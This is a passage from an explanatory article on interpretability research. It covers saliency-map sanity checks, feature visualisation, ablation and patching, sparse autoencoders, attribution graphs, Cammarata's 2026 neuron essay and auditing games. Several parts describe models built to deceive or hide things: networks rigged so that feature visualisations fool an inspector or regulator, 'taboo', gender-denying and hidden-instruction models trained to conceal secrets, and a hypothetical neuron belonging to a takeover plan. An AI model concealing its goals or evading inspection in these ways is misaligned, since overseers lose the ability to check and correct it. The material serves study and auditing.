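Adebayo and colleagues explain why saliency maps of a random network can still look sensible. In a simple convolutional network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a patch of even colour and changes at an edge, so the map shows edges whatever the weights are. Multiplying by the input also adds structure. The black background of a handwritten digit has the value zero, so its relevance is zero in every network, and the digit stands out. An ordinary edge detector,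 which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may conclude that the network relied on the bird, although the outline comes from the photograph.

These tests can rule out a method for some purposes, such as debugging a model, but a method that passes may still be wrong. For example, a map of random numbers would pass if the numbers depended on the model's weights. Adebayo and colleagues call their paper a stepping stone rather than a verdict on existing methods.

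Researchers still use the 2018 tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomised. It also suggests that random weights may make a network's gradients noisier, so part of the change in a map may just be noise. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to models that locate objects as well as name them, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) includes both tests in its review of the field. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps of a newer type of image classifier changed greatly when its weights were randomised. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees, but the test cannot establish that.

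### Synthesising an image that activates a unit

A saliency map leaves the photograph as it is, while feature visualisation changes the pixels. The procedure starts from random noise and computes the gradient of one unit's activation with respect to every pixel. It then nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. A general form of the objective is

x̂ = arg maxₓ [a(x) − λP(x)]

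where x̂ is the finished image, a(x) is the unit's activation, P(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty matters.

Without this kind of restriction, known as regularisation, the result usually looks like noise. Suppose a unit adds up 50,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Raising each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 increases the total by 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5. Nobody would notice the change, but it might raise the activation more than adding a dog to the image would. Gradient ascent finds these patterns because they increase the activation fastest.

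Many versions of the method therefore shift or rotate the image slightly before each step. A pattern that depends on the exact position of thousands of pixels no longer activates the unit when it moves by one pixel, but an ear or a wheel still does. The finished image then reflects what the method's designers think images should look like, as well as what the network responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, remark that these pictures can be "equal parts art and engineering as they are science". The pictures also show only a unit's strongest response, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars may yield a picture of only one of them.

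### Feature visualisations that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) set out to build a network whose visualisations were false. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier. The circuit used two existing units, one that responded to feathers and one that responded to donuts, and a small new classifier that could tell photographs from synthetic images.

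The circuit's output copied the feather unit when the input was a photograph and the donut unit when it was synthetic, because the added classifier blocked the other unit's signal in each case. Anyone visualising the output would therefore see a donut, even though the output responded to feathers in photographs. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time, because images made from random noise never look much like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used such circuits to shuffle the visualisations of the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, they could make the visualisation show the Mona Lisa.

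The researchers also did this without a classifier. Feature visualisations activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so they added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then looked almost the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

A company could in principle use such tricks to get a model past a regulator's inspection. Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will ever be realistic. But the tricks show that inspecting a model can fail in the same way as testing its behaviour, if part of the model responds differently to an inspection than to ordinary use.

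Their next experiment used an unmodified network, Inception-V1. They visualised the units in its last layer, each of which stands for a known class. They then fed each picture back into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those from real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0. In those layers, the picture for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of pizza as to photographs of cats. Similarity to photographs of the same class increased only in the last third.

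Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. This may be slightly too strong, because a picture of cat faces floating in a void would activate many units differently from a photograph of one cat on a sofa, even if the "cat" unit responded to the same faces in both. But the mismatch also appears in middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should resemble a cat.

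They also prove a limit that better pictures can't remove. Suppose a unit's input is a single number between 0 and 1, and we know that its activation has a minimum of 0 at input 0 and a maximum of 1 at input 1. At input 0.5, the activation could be 0.5 if the response is a straight line, 0 if it stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.99, or 1 if it reaches its maximum at 0.01 and stays there. The safest guess is 0.5, but it may be wrong by as much as 0.5. Similarly, for any neural network there is another with the same extremes whose activations can't be predicted from those extremes any better than by guessing halfway. Even for much simpler functions, knowing the extremes doesn't guarantee a better prediction. It does if the unit's response is known to be a constant or a straight line in one input.

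This proof concerns the worst case, and people may do well with the units that training normally produces. Only an experiment can measure how well they do. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, though not to confirm a claim about it, and they advise combining it with examples from the dataset.

### People predicting what a unit responds to

Borowski and colleagues ran such an experiment on Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated part of the network and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then had to choose which of two new photographs would strongly activate that part. The reference images were either synthetic, made with a widely used method that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017, or ordinary photographs, used as a simple baseline.

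The ten participants in the first study were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. If people either know the answer or guess, these scores mean that they knew it in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs.

A second study with 23 participants found a larger gap in accuracy, 72% for synthetic images against 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than people with little experience of such networks. In the first study, units that looked easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones. Seeing one strongly activating image instead of eighteen lowered accuracy to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Some participants said the synthetic images were exhausting to understand.

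One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage as reference images, because the two images to choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of the experiment is to explain how a unit responds to natural images. This seems right for most uses of a classifier, although a synthetic image might be better for predicting how a unit would respond to something unusual.

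Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test whether larger models are easier to interpret. They might be, because a larger network has more units and might not need to store several features in each. The study compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, and included some trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of them passed all the quality checks.

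None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. Synthetic images were worse than photographs for all nine, though they helped more for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. This fits the explanation of why unregularised images look like noise, since a network trained this way should respond less to noise patterns.

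Even the 80% accuracy overstated how well people understood the units, because the test photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two of the models with photographs from around the 99th percentile. These still activate the unit more than about 99% of the others do, but accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had learned to recognise what a unit responds to most, but not much about the rest of its behaviour.

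These studies show that pictures can help people predict things about a unit that they otherwise could not. This is a stricter test of legibility than asking people whether a picture makes sense, but it reveals little about whether they understand the whole model. A decision depends on many units and on the weights between them, which the participants never see. If a decision depended on ten units, and someone had an independent 80% chance of predicting each one correctly, they would get all ten right only 11% of the time. The task also relies on the assumption that a single unit is the right thing to study. If a feature is a direction spread across many units, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, people could do well on every unit and still miss the feature.

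The largest of these models has about a hundredth as many weights as Gemma 2 9B, so the results can't be extended to today's language models. Human testing would also be expensive at that scale. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that covering the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet alone would cost about $25,000, and they released their data so that others could develop automatic measures. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes one such measure and validates it against human judgements. Such a measure could rank many more units, but it can't be more informative than the human task it is based on.

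### People and a network classifying the same fragments

Experiments on saliency maps cover up the parts of a photograph that the map marks as unimportant and test whether people can still recognise what remains. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues) showed people only 5% of each image, using 60 photographs of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields).

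Müller and colleagues chose the visible part of each photograph in four ways. Two relied on people, who either had their eyes tracked as they classified the full photograph or drew around the important area. The other two used saliency maps of a ResNet-152 network, made with Grad-CAM or with XRAI, which divides the image into regions and ranks them. Participants read a label such as "windmill", saw a fragment, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. The experiment was run twice with 24 people each time, and the second version was harder because the wrong label always came from the same type of scene as the correct one. The researchers then gave the fragments to the network and checked whether the correct class was among its top five predictions out of 365 classes.

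| How the fragment was chosen | People's errors: objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes | Network's accuracy: objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% | 0% | 5% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% | 0% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Neither saliency method was better overall. Grad-CAM often showed the base of a lighthouse and hid the more distinctive top, but it did well indoors, where it tended to show the dishes on a dining table. XRAI worked well for objects, but indoors it showed chair seats, table legs or dark computer screens. When 32 of the participants later rated the fragments, their ratings followed much the same pattern.

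Strangely, the network recognised objects far more often from people's drawings than from the regions its own saliency maps marked as most important. The maps may be unfaithful, but the network could also have struggled because a photograph that is 95% black is unlike anything in its training data. The result also covers only 20 photographs of objects. The network failed on every indoor scene with that much blacked out, and did better when more of the image was visible. Fragments from eye movements were often scattered blobs, which seem to have been much harder for the network to recognise than for people.

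Dawoud and colleagues turned the task into an online game. Seventy-six people registered and played 3,836 rounds. In each round, a photograph appeared bit by bit, most important pixels first, until the player named the object or a minute ran out. Players succeeded in 84% of rounds when relevance propagation set the order, 75% with occlusion, and 81% when the order came from regions that other people had marked as important. They succeeded in 88% with a network designed to compare parts of an image with learned examples, but this method also revealed more pixels, about 4,700 on average compared with 3,000 to 3,350 for the others. The computed maps had little correlation with the human ones, so people could recognise an object from quite different parts of it.

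Both experiments measure whether people can recognise the object, not whether they understand the model. In one well-known case, a classifier mislabelled huskies as wolves when there was snow in the picture. A faithful map would highlight the snow, but a player who saw only snow could not name the animal, so the map would score badly because it had exposed the fault. A map that highlighted the dog's face would score well and hide the problem. Dawoud and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that showing only the top 10–15% of an image may leave out evidence of such shortcuts.

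These studies also don't show whether saliency maps are useful in practice, since people would do better with the whole photograph. Müller and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people did see the whole image, and the maps did not make them more accurate at classifying it in either one. In another study they cite, maps helped people discover a model's biases and its visual strategy, but did not help them understand its failures. This suggests that a map is more useful for examining the model than for checking a single answer.

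### Heatmaps and trust

An explanation may make people trust a system more without helping them judge whether the system is right. Rabethge and Bentler (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Picture-Based Explanations*, studied this with 32 people from industrial laundries and a company that builds laundry systems. The participants saw 20 decisions by a network that sorts laundry, each with a number showing how certain the network was. Eighteen of the participants also saw a heatmap made with a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation. All 32 rated how each decision affected their confidence, from 1 (strongly weakened it) to 5 (strongly strengthened it).

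Average confidence was almost the same with heatmaps (2.93) as without (2.86). But it was 3.64 for heatmaps the researchers considered plausible, such as one showing the clear outline of a pair of trousers, and only 2.22 for implausible ones, such as one highlighting the conveyor belt. Rabethge and Bentler take this as a sign that people pay attention to explanations and don't trust them blindly.

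However, the participants never saw the original photographs, and the certainty figures were random numbers. The study therefore measured whether a heatmap looked reasonable to them, not whether their trust was justified. If the network had used the conveyor belt, lower confidence was the right response. But Guided Backpropagation can outline an object clearly even when the network's weights are random, so a plausible picture of this kind is no reason to trust the network.

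## Experiments that take a model apart and change its components

People who can predict when a unit will be active may still not know what its activity does to the rest of the network, so researchers change the unit and see what happens to the output. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, compares this to research on mice. His team guesses what a part of the model does, turns it off, and checks whether the model stops doing it. AI researchers have an easier job than biologists because, as a summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* notes, they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input.

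The experiment is most convincing when researchers predict the result beforehand. If a researcher claims that a unit detects French, removing it should make the model worse at French without affecting its English. The prediction about English matters just as much, because removing a random piece of a network might harm both.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero. The spam filter described at the start gave a score of 0.4 to a message with two links and one mention of the recipient's name. Unit A's activation was 2 and unit B's was 1. Setting unit A's activation to zero changes the score to 0.8 × 0 − 1.2 × 1 = −1.2, so the message goes to the inbox.

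In a large network, a component may never be zero in normal use, so setting it to zero may change the output only because later layers receive unfamiliar values. Many researchers instead set the component to its average over many inputs. Unit A's average over the two example messages is 1, which gives a score of −0.4, and the message still goes to the inbox, but by a smaller margin.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It needs two inputs that produce different outputs, such as a message that goes to spam and one without links that goes to the inbox.

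| Run | Activations (A, B) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | (2, 1) | 0.4 | Spam |
| First message, with A from the second | (0, 1) | −1.2 | Inbox |
| First message, with B from the second | (2, 2) | −0.8 | Inbox |
| Second message | (0, 2) | −2.4 | Inbox |
| Second message, with A from the first | (2, 2) | −0.8 | Inbox |
| Second message, with B from the first | (0, 1) | −1.2 | Inbox |

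Patching either unit alone moves the first message out of the spam folder, but does not move the second message into it. A researcher who patched in only one direction could conclude that unit A fully determines the classification or has no effect on it, depending on the direction.

Steering adds a chosen vector to a layer's activations. A common choice is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input. With one message of each kind, the difference is (2, 1) − (0, 2) = (2, −1). Adding it to the second message's activations gives (2, 1) and sends the message to spam. Adding half of it gives (1, 1.5) and a score of −1, which isn't enough to send the message to spam. In a large model, researchers have to scale the vector so that it changes the behaviour they care about without turning the output into nonsense.

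A successful intervention shows that a component can affect the output, but not that it normally does what its label suggests. The website *Neuron Persona Library* gives an extreme example. Its makers pushed the activation of each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one neuron at a time, and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. The model probably doesn't have tens of thousands of neurons dedicated to storing identities. Ablation can also miss a component that matters if another takes over its function.

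### Splitting activations with a sparse autoencoder

A neuron with several meanings is a poor target for these experiments. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responded to French text and another that responded to six unrelated short sequences of tokens. Silencing the second neuron would interfere with how the model processes all six. Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide targets that each have a single meaning.

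A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by its own direction from a learned dictionary, and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here W and b are the encoder's weights and constants, and d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary's directions. Training adjusts all of them to minimise the loss

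L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. The number λ, which the researcher chooses, sets how much sparsity matters. (Some later versions have no penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the largest entries.)

The two-neuron layer described earlier stored dogs, French and tax as three arrows 120 degrees apart. Suppose an autoencoder has learned those arrows as its dictionary. An English text about dogs gives x = (1, 0). The encoding (1, 0, 0), meaning dogs and nothing else, reconstructs x perfectly, but so does (2, 1, 1), because the three arrows cancel out when added in equal amounts. Only the penalty distinguishes the correct encoding from the other, since it is λ for the first and 4λ for the second.

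The penalty can also favour the wrong encoding. A text about dogs with a little French gave (0.9, 0.17). If the encoder uses dot products and ReLU, as before, it produces (0.9, 0, 0). The decoder turns that into (0.9, 0), which misses the second neuron's 0.17. With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.17² + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.21. The correct encoding, (1, 0.2, 0), has no reconstruction error, but its penalty is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, so training would favour an encoder that leaves out the French. With λ = 0.05, the losses are about 0.075 and 0.06, so the correct encoding has the lower loss. The features a sparse autoencoder finds therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

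In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used sparse autoencoders to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could interpret. The features come without names, so somebody still has to look at the texts that activate each one and work out what they have in common.

In 2024, Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found millions of features in one of its layers. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) recounts that when the researchers amplified this feature, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated answers. They had set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, so the experiment shows what the feature promotes but reveals less about its role in ordinary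 conversation. Anthropic said that mapping the features did not explain all of the model's computation or show that the model was safer. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, did similar experiments on a smaller open model in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*.

### Following one answer through an attribution graph

Attribution graphs are meant to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, one prompt at a time, which a dictionary of features doesn't show. Lindsey and colleagues used them to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, as described earlier, but their easiest graph to follow is about geography.

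To make a graph, researchers first train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features learn to predict the output of the model's layers of neurons, so it can replace those layers. Each feature active on the prompt becomes a node. The number on an arrow between two nodes is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second. In the spam filter, the arrow from unit A to the output would have the number 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. "Error nodes" hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and nobody knows what they mean. Finally, researchers delete the nodes and arrows that contribute little, and group similar features by hand.

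Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Their graph has these steps:

1. "Dallas" activates a group of features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activates features that promote the names of capital cities.
3. Both groups activate features that promote the word "Austin".
4. Those features raise the score for "Austin", and the model outputs it.

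There is also a weaker arrow straight from Dallas to Austin, which bypasses Texas.

If the model uses the state to find the capital, as this graph indicates, replacing the state should change the capital it gives. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia it answered "Atlanta", and with features for the Byzantine Empire it answered "Constantinople". A model that had only memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair would not have changed its answers this way.

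Arora and colleagues later studied the same kind of question using ordinary neurons instead of a transcoder. They also found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. So the intermediate step doesn't seem to be an artefact of Anthropic's method.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. The graphs also don't explain the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. A graph can show that information from "Dallas" reached the end of the sentence, but not why attention moved it from that token.

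The transcoders are imperfect too. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports tests on an 18-layer model. When the largest transcoder replaced all of the model's layers of neurons, the resulting model predicted the same most likely next token as the original only about half the time. The error nodes correct for this in any one graph, but only by adding back computation that nobody has explained.

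### Whether sparse autoencoders are worth the trouble

Like DeepMind's 2025 work mentioned earlier, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained probes on 113 datasets, using a model's raw activations for some probes and features from a sparse autoencoder for others. They deliberately included hard conditions in which features with clear meanings ought to help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The probes that used features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the researchers' other methods brought no consistent improvement.

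AxBench, another test from 2025, compares ways of detecting and steering concepts in language models. The best steering method was to ask for the concept in the prompt. One of the best detectors was the difference between two averages, the same calculation that gave (2, −1) for the spam filter. Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who helped create AxBench, notes in *Methodological disaster zone* that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines.

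These comparisons aren't entirely fair to sparse autoencoders, which can find features nobody was looking for. A probe needs labelled examples of a property somebody has already thought of, so a team that doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't train one. For detecting requests for weapons, though, a probe is probably the better choice.

Discovering features is only useful if they are real, which is also in doubt. Researchers have applied the 2018 test of saliency maps to sparse autoencoders by training the autoencoders on language models with random weights. Some features of properly trained models clearly came from what the model had learned, but the usual summary scores often didn't show whether an autoencoder had found such features. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* adds that different teams got different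 features from the same model. Features that had seemed precise also turned out to be vague. For instance, one that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any loosely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

### Cammarata's argument that networks are already readable

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons had clear meanings all along and that researchers had misread them. Cammarata helped create the view he now rejects. In 2020, he and Chris Olah, who now leads interpretability research at Anthropic, published *Zoom In*, in which they tried to reverse-engineer the image classifier Inception-V1 neuron by neuron. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), the main obstacle was polysemantic neurons, for which superposition became the leading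 explanation.

The standard example was neuron 4e:55, which responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces, flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. According to the Hindustan Times, it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

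Leiphone's *Overturning Everything* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, describes how Cammarata checked this. Older feature visualisations exaggerated fur and whiskers because the network's training photographs contained so many cats and dogs. Cammarata adjusted the regularisation so that the synthetic images activated the network more like real photographs do. He also looked at both "poles" of the neuron, the inputs that raise its value most and those that lower it most. The negative pole of 4e:55 consists of round objects such as balls and wheels, which fits the idea that the neuron measures how pointed something is. This pole is a clue to what the neuron measures, but the neuron doesn't pass negative values to the next layer, because ReLU in Inception-V1 turns them into zero.

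*Zoom In* had also claimed that the network stored information about cars in neurons that detect dogs. Cammarata used AI agents to trace and ablate the neurons involved, and concluded that they detect any symmetrical object that faces the camera. Information about a car passes through them on its way to the part of the network that classifies cars. He says Inception-V1 has more than a hundred such neurons, which respond to a pose rather than a particular kind of object.

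Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one job in training and then branches out to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the network had combined them at random. Recursive generalisation is the opposite of superposition, which puts unrelated things in one neuron. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses, and to some Bengali text. The addresses, once decoded, contained "pr" words.

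Cammarata cut one layer of Inception-V1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch to see whether having so few neurons would lead it to use superposition. He reports that all ten neurons were easy to interpret. They were broader than the original neurons, with one for curves and rings replacing ten that had each detected curves at a different angle.

This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because superposition appeared in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues only when features were rare. Curves and circles are very common in photographs, so the superposition hypothesis might predict the same result. Cammarata also found that sparse autoencoders produced features several times broader than the original neurons. But *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used them on the same network and found detectors for curves at angles that no single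 neuron seemed to cover.

His figures for language models are what attracted most attention:

| Model | What Cammarata counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | Neurons that his project at OpenAI could interpret | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 (preliminary) | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
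| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 (preliminary) | Poles with two related jobs | About 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 (preliminary) | Poles not yet understood | 2–4% |

Qwen3-32B is an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, and promises details in a technical paper. Many of the neurons he describes are very specific. One tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative.

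Cammarata argues more broadly that each neuron someone understands makes its neighbours easier to interpret, as in a crossword, so understanding the whole network may be easier than finding one vague concept in it, such as deception. The last step of his argument is that studying a network's own neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, which he calls "highly speculative". He also no longer thinks of neurons mainly as nouns, and Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him comparing them to "control flow", the parts of a program that decide which other parts run.

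### What the critics dispute

Some readers were ecstatic, including an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Specialists were mostly calmer. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

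Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because they measure different things. A label such as "V shapes" describes what makes a neuron active, but not how the network computes that activity from the pixels or what the thousands of neurons in later layers do with it.

Nanda makes this objection most clearly. He says that even if researchers understand part of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the Hindustan Times, he gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that is part of a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is also active. Both labels would be correct, but researchers couldn't infer the plan from them. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which can form more than a trillion pairs, and a plan could involve many more than two neurons. Nanda therefore wants explanations of how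 neurons work together in circuits. Cammarata agrees that the connections matter, and he tried to trace some in his study of the car neurons, but his headline percentages describe individual neurons.

IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) that Nanda also thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His complaint about definitions seems justified, because with enough effort people can find something in common between almost any two things. Hyperdimensional gives the made-up example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all of which Italy produces. Such a label is useful only if it predicts new cases, such as whether the neuron also responds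 to Italian shoes. The label "V shapes" does fairly well by this standard, because it covers pool tables and leaves out snails. Readers can't yet tell how many of the neurons in Cammarata's samples have labels that would do as well.

As Mowshowitz points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are also for different models, so they aren't directly comparable. The 1.7% and 70% figures are for the same model, and sampling error on 500 neurons is only about four percentage points. But the 2023 project scored a label by how well it predicted a neuron's activations, and a neuron can have one main meaning even if its label predicts its activations badly.

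Experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that this difference matters. Cammarata says that more than 99% of the neurons in the last layer of ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, have clear explanations. Yet participants in the experiments did no better on a ConvNeXt model than on Inception-V1, and they did much worse on the two retested models when the photographs were less extreme. They had already seen both poles of each unit and had real photographs to guide them, so better synthetic images can't fully explain the disagreement. A written label such as "V shapes" might have helped them. An experiment could settle this by giving people Cammarata's labels and asking them to predict activations across the whole range.

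Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. The essay has not been peer reviewed, and the technical paper that should make replication possible had not appeared by the end of October 2026. Arora and colleagues offer some independent support for part of the argument. They found that circuits of ordinary neurons can be about as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control what the model did on a grammar task. But the neurons in a small circuit could still have several meanings each.

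### Who can read the results

The graph for Dallas fits on a page because researchers merged its features into a few groups and named them. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the graph for one short prompt often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows after they have deleted the unimportant parts. A loan applicant could follow the four steps from Dallas to Austin, but not the graph they came from, so she would have to trust whoever grouped the features.

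Labelling every neuron in a large model is also too much work for people. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so one person who spent a minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 27 years.

Researchers have therefore handed much of this work to AI models. Willison's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes a 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 labelled the neurons of the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages of text together with one neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from that explanation alone, and the score measured how closely its predictions matched the real activations. If a neuron responds to every number but the explanation is "years", the predictions will be right for "1987" and wrong for "12 eggs", which lowers the score.

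Automatic labels have improved since then. Another group produced descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. On the group's own automated measure, these scored 0.61 on average, and descriptions written by people scored 0.55. The lower score means that even a person's careful description often predicted the neuron's behaviour poorly.

Cammarata now uses teams of AI agents to run experiments as well as write labels. This makes it feasible to study models with millions of neurons, but people then depend on one AI system to explain another. Someone who reads only the labels can't tell whether the agents made mistakes or were dishonest. Checking a sample of the labels by intervention would help. If an agent labels a neuron as a French detector, a researcher can silence the neuron and measure the model's performance in French and in English, without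 having to trust the agent. This would catch labels that are simply wrong, but it would miss a case like Nanda's neuron for pointed objects unless the researcher happened to test that neuron together with the one for socks.

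## Translating activations into words, tested on models with known secrets

A label such as "V shapes" describes what a neuron responds to across thousands of inputs. Language models can also describe what another model represents at a single moment, such as just before it answers a question, in a plain sentence such as "the user is probably a nurse". These sentences are hard to check because there is usually no independent record of what the model represented. Researchers therefore try these methods on models whose secrets they know because they put them there through training.

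### Secrets with an answer key

In an auditing game, one team trains a fact, goal or flaw into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The first team knows the answer, so it can count how often the investigators are right. Most interpretability research has no ground truth to check its findings against.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used three kinds of model that Cywiński and colleagues had built for this purpose:

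- "Taboo" models give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never say it. There are 20 of them, each with its own word.
- "User gender" models answer as if the user were a man, or as if the user were a woman, but deny knowing the user's gender.
- "Side constraint" models receive an extra instruction in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. They follow the instruction without revealing it.

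A method that finds these secrets may still miss a flaw that arose in ordinary training. Training on one narrow subject can leave traces in a model's activations that make the secret unusually easy to read. The training data for the Taboo and gender models was 90% ordinary chat to reduce this effect. Each model still has just one added behavior, whereas a commercial model's training changes many things at once.

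Investigators in a game also know that there is something to find. Suppose a method flags 90% of flawed models but also 5% of sound ones. Among 1,000 models, 10 of them flawed, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 50. A game that includes only flawed models would measure the 90% detection rate but not the false alarms.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It starts as a copy of the model under investigation, known as the target. To ask about a film review, researchers run the review through the target and save a few activation vectors from one layer. They then give the oracle the question "Is this a positive sentiment?", preceded by one placeholder token for each saved vector. After the oracle's second layer, they add each saved vector v to the oracle's own vector h at one of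 the placeholders:

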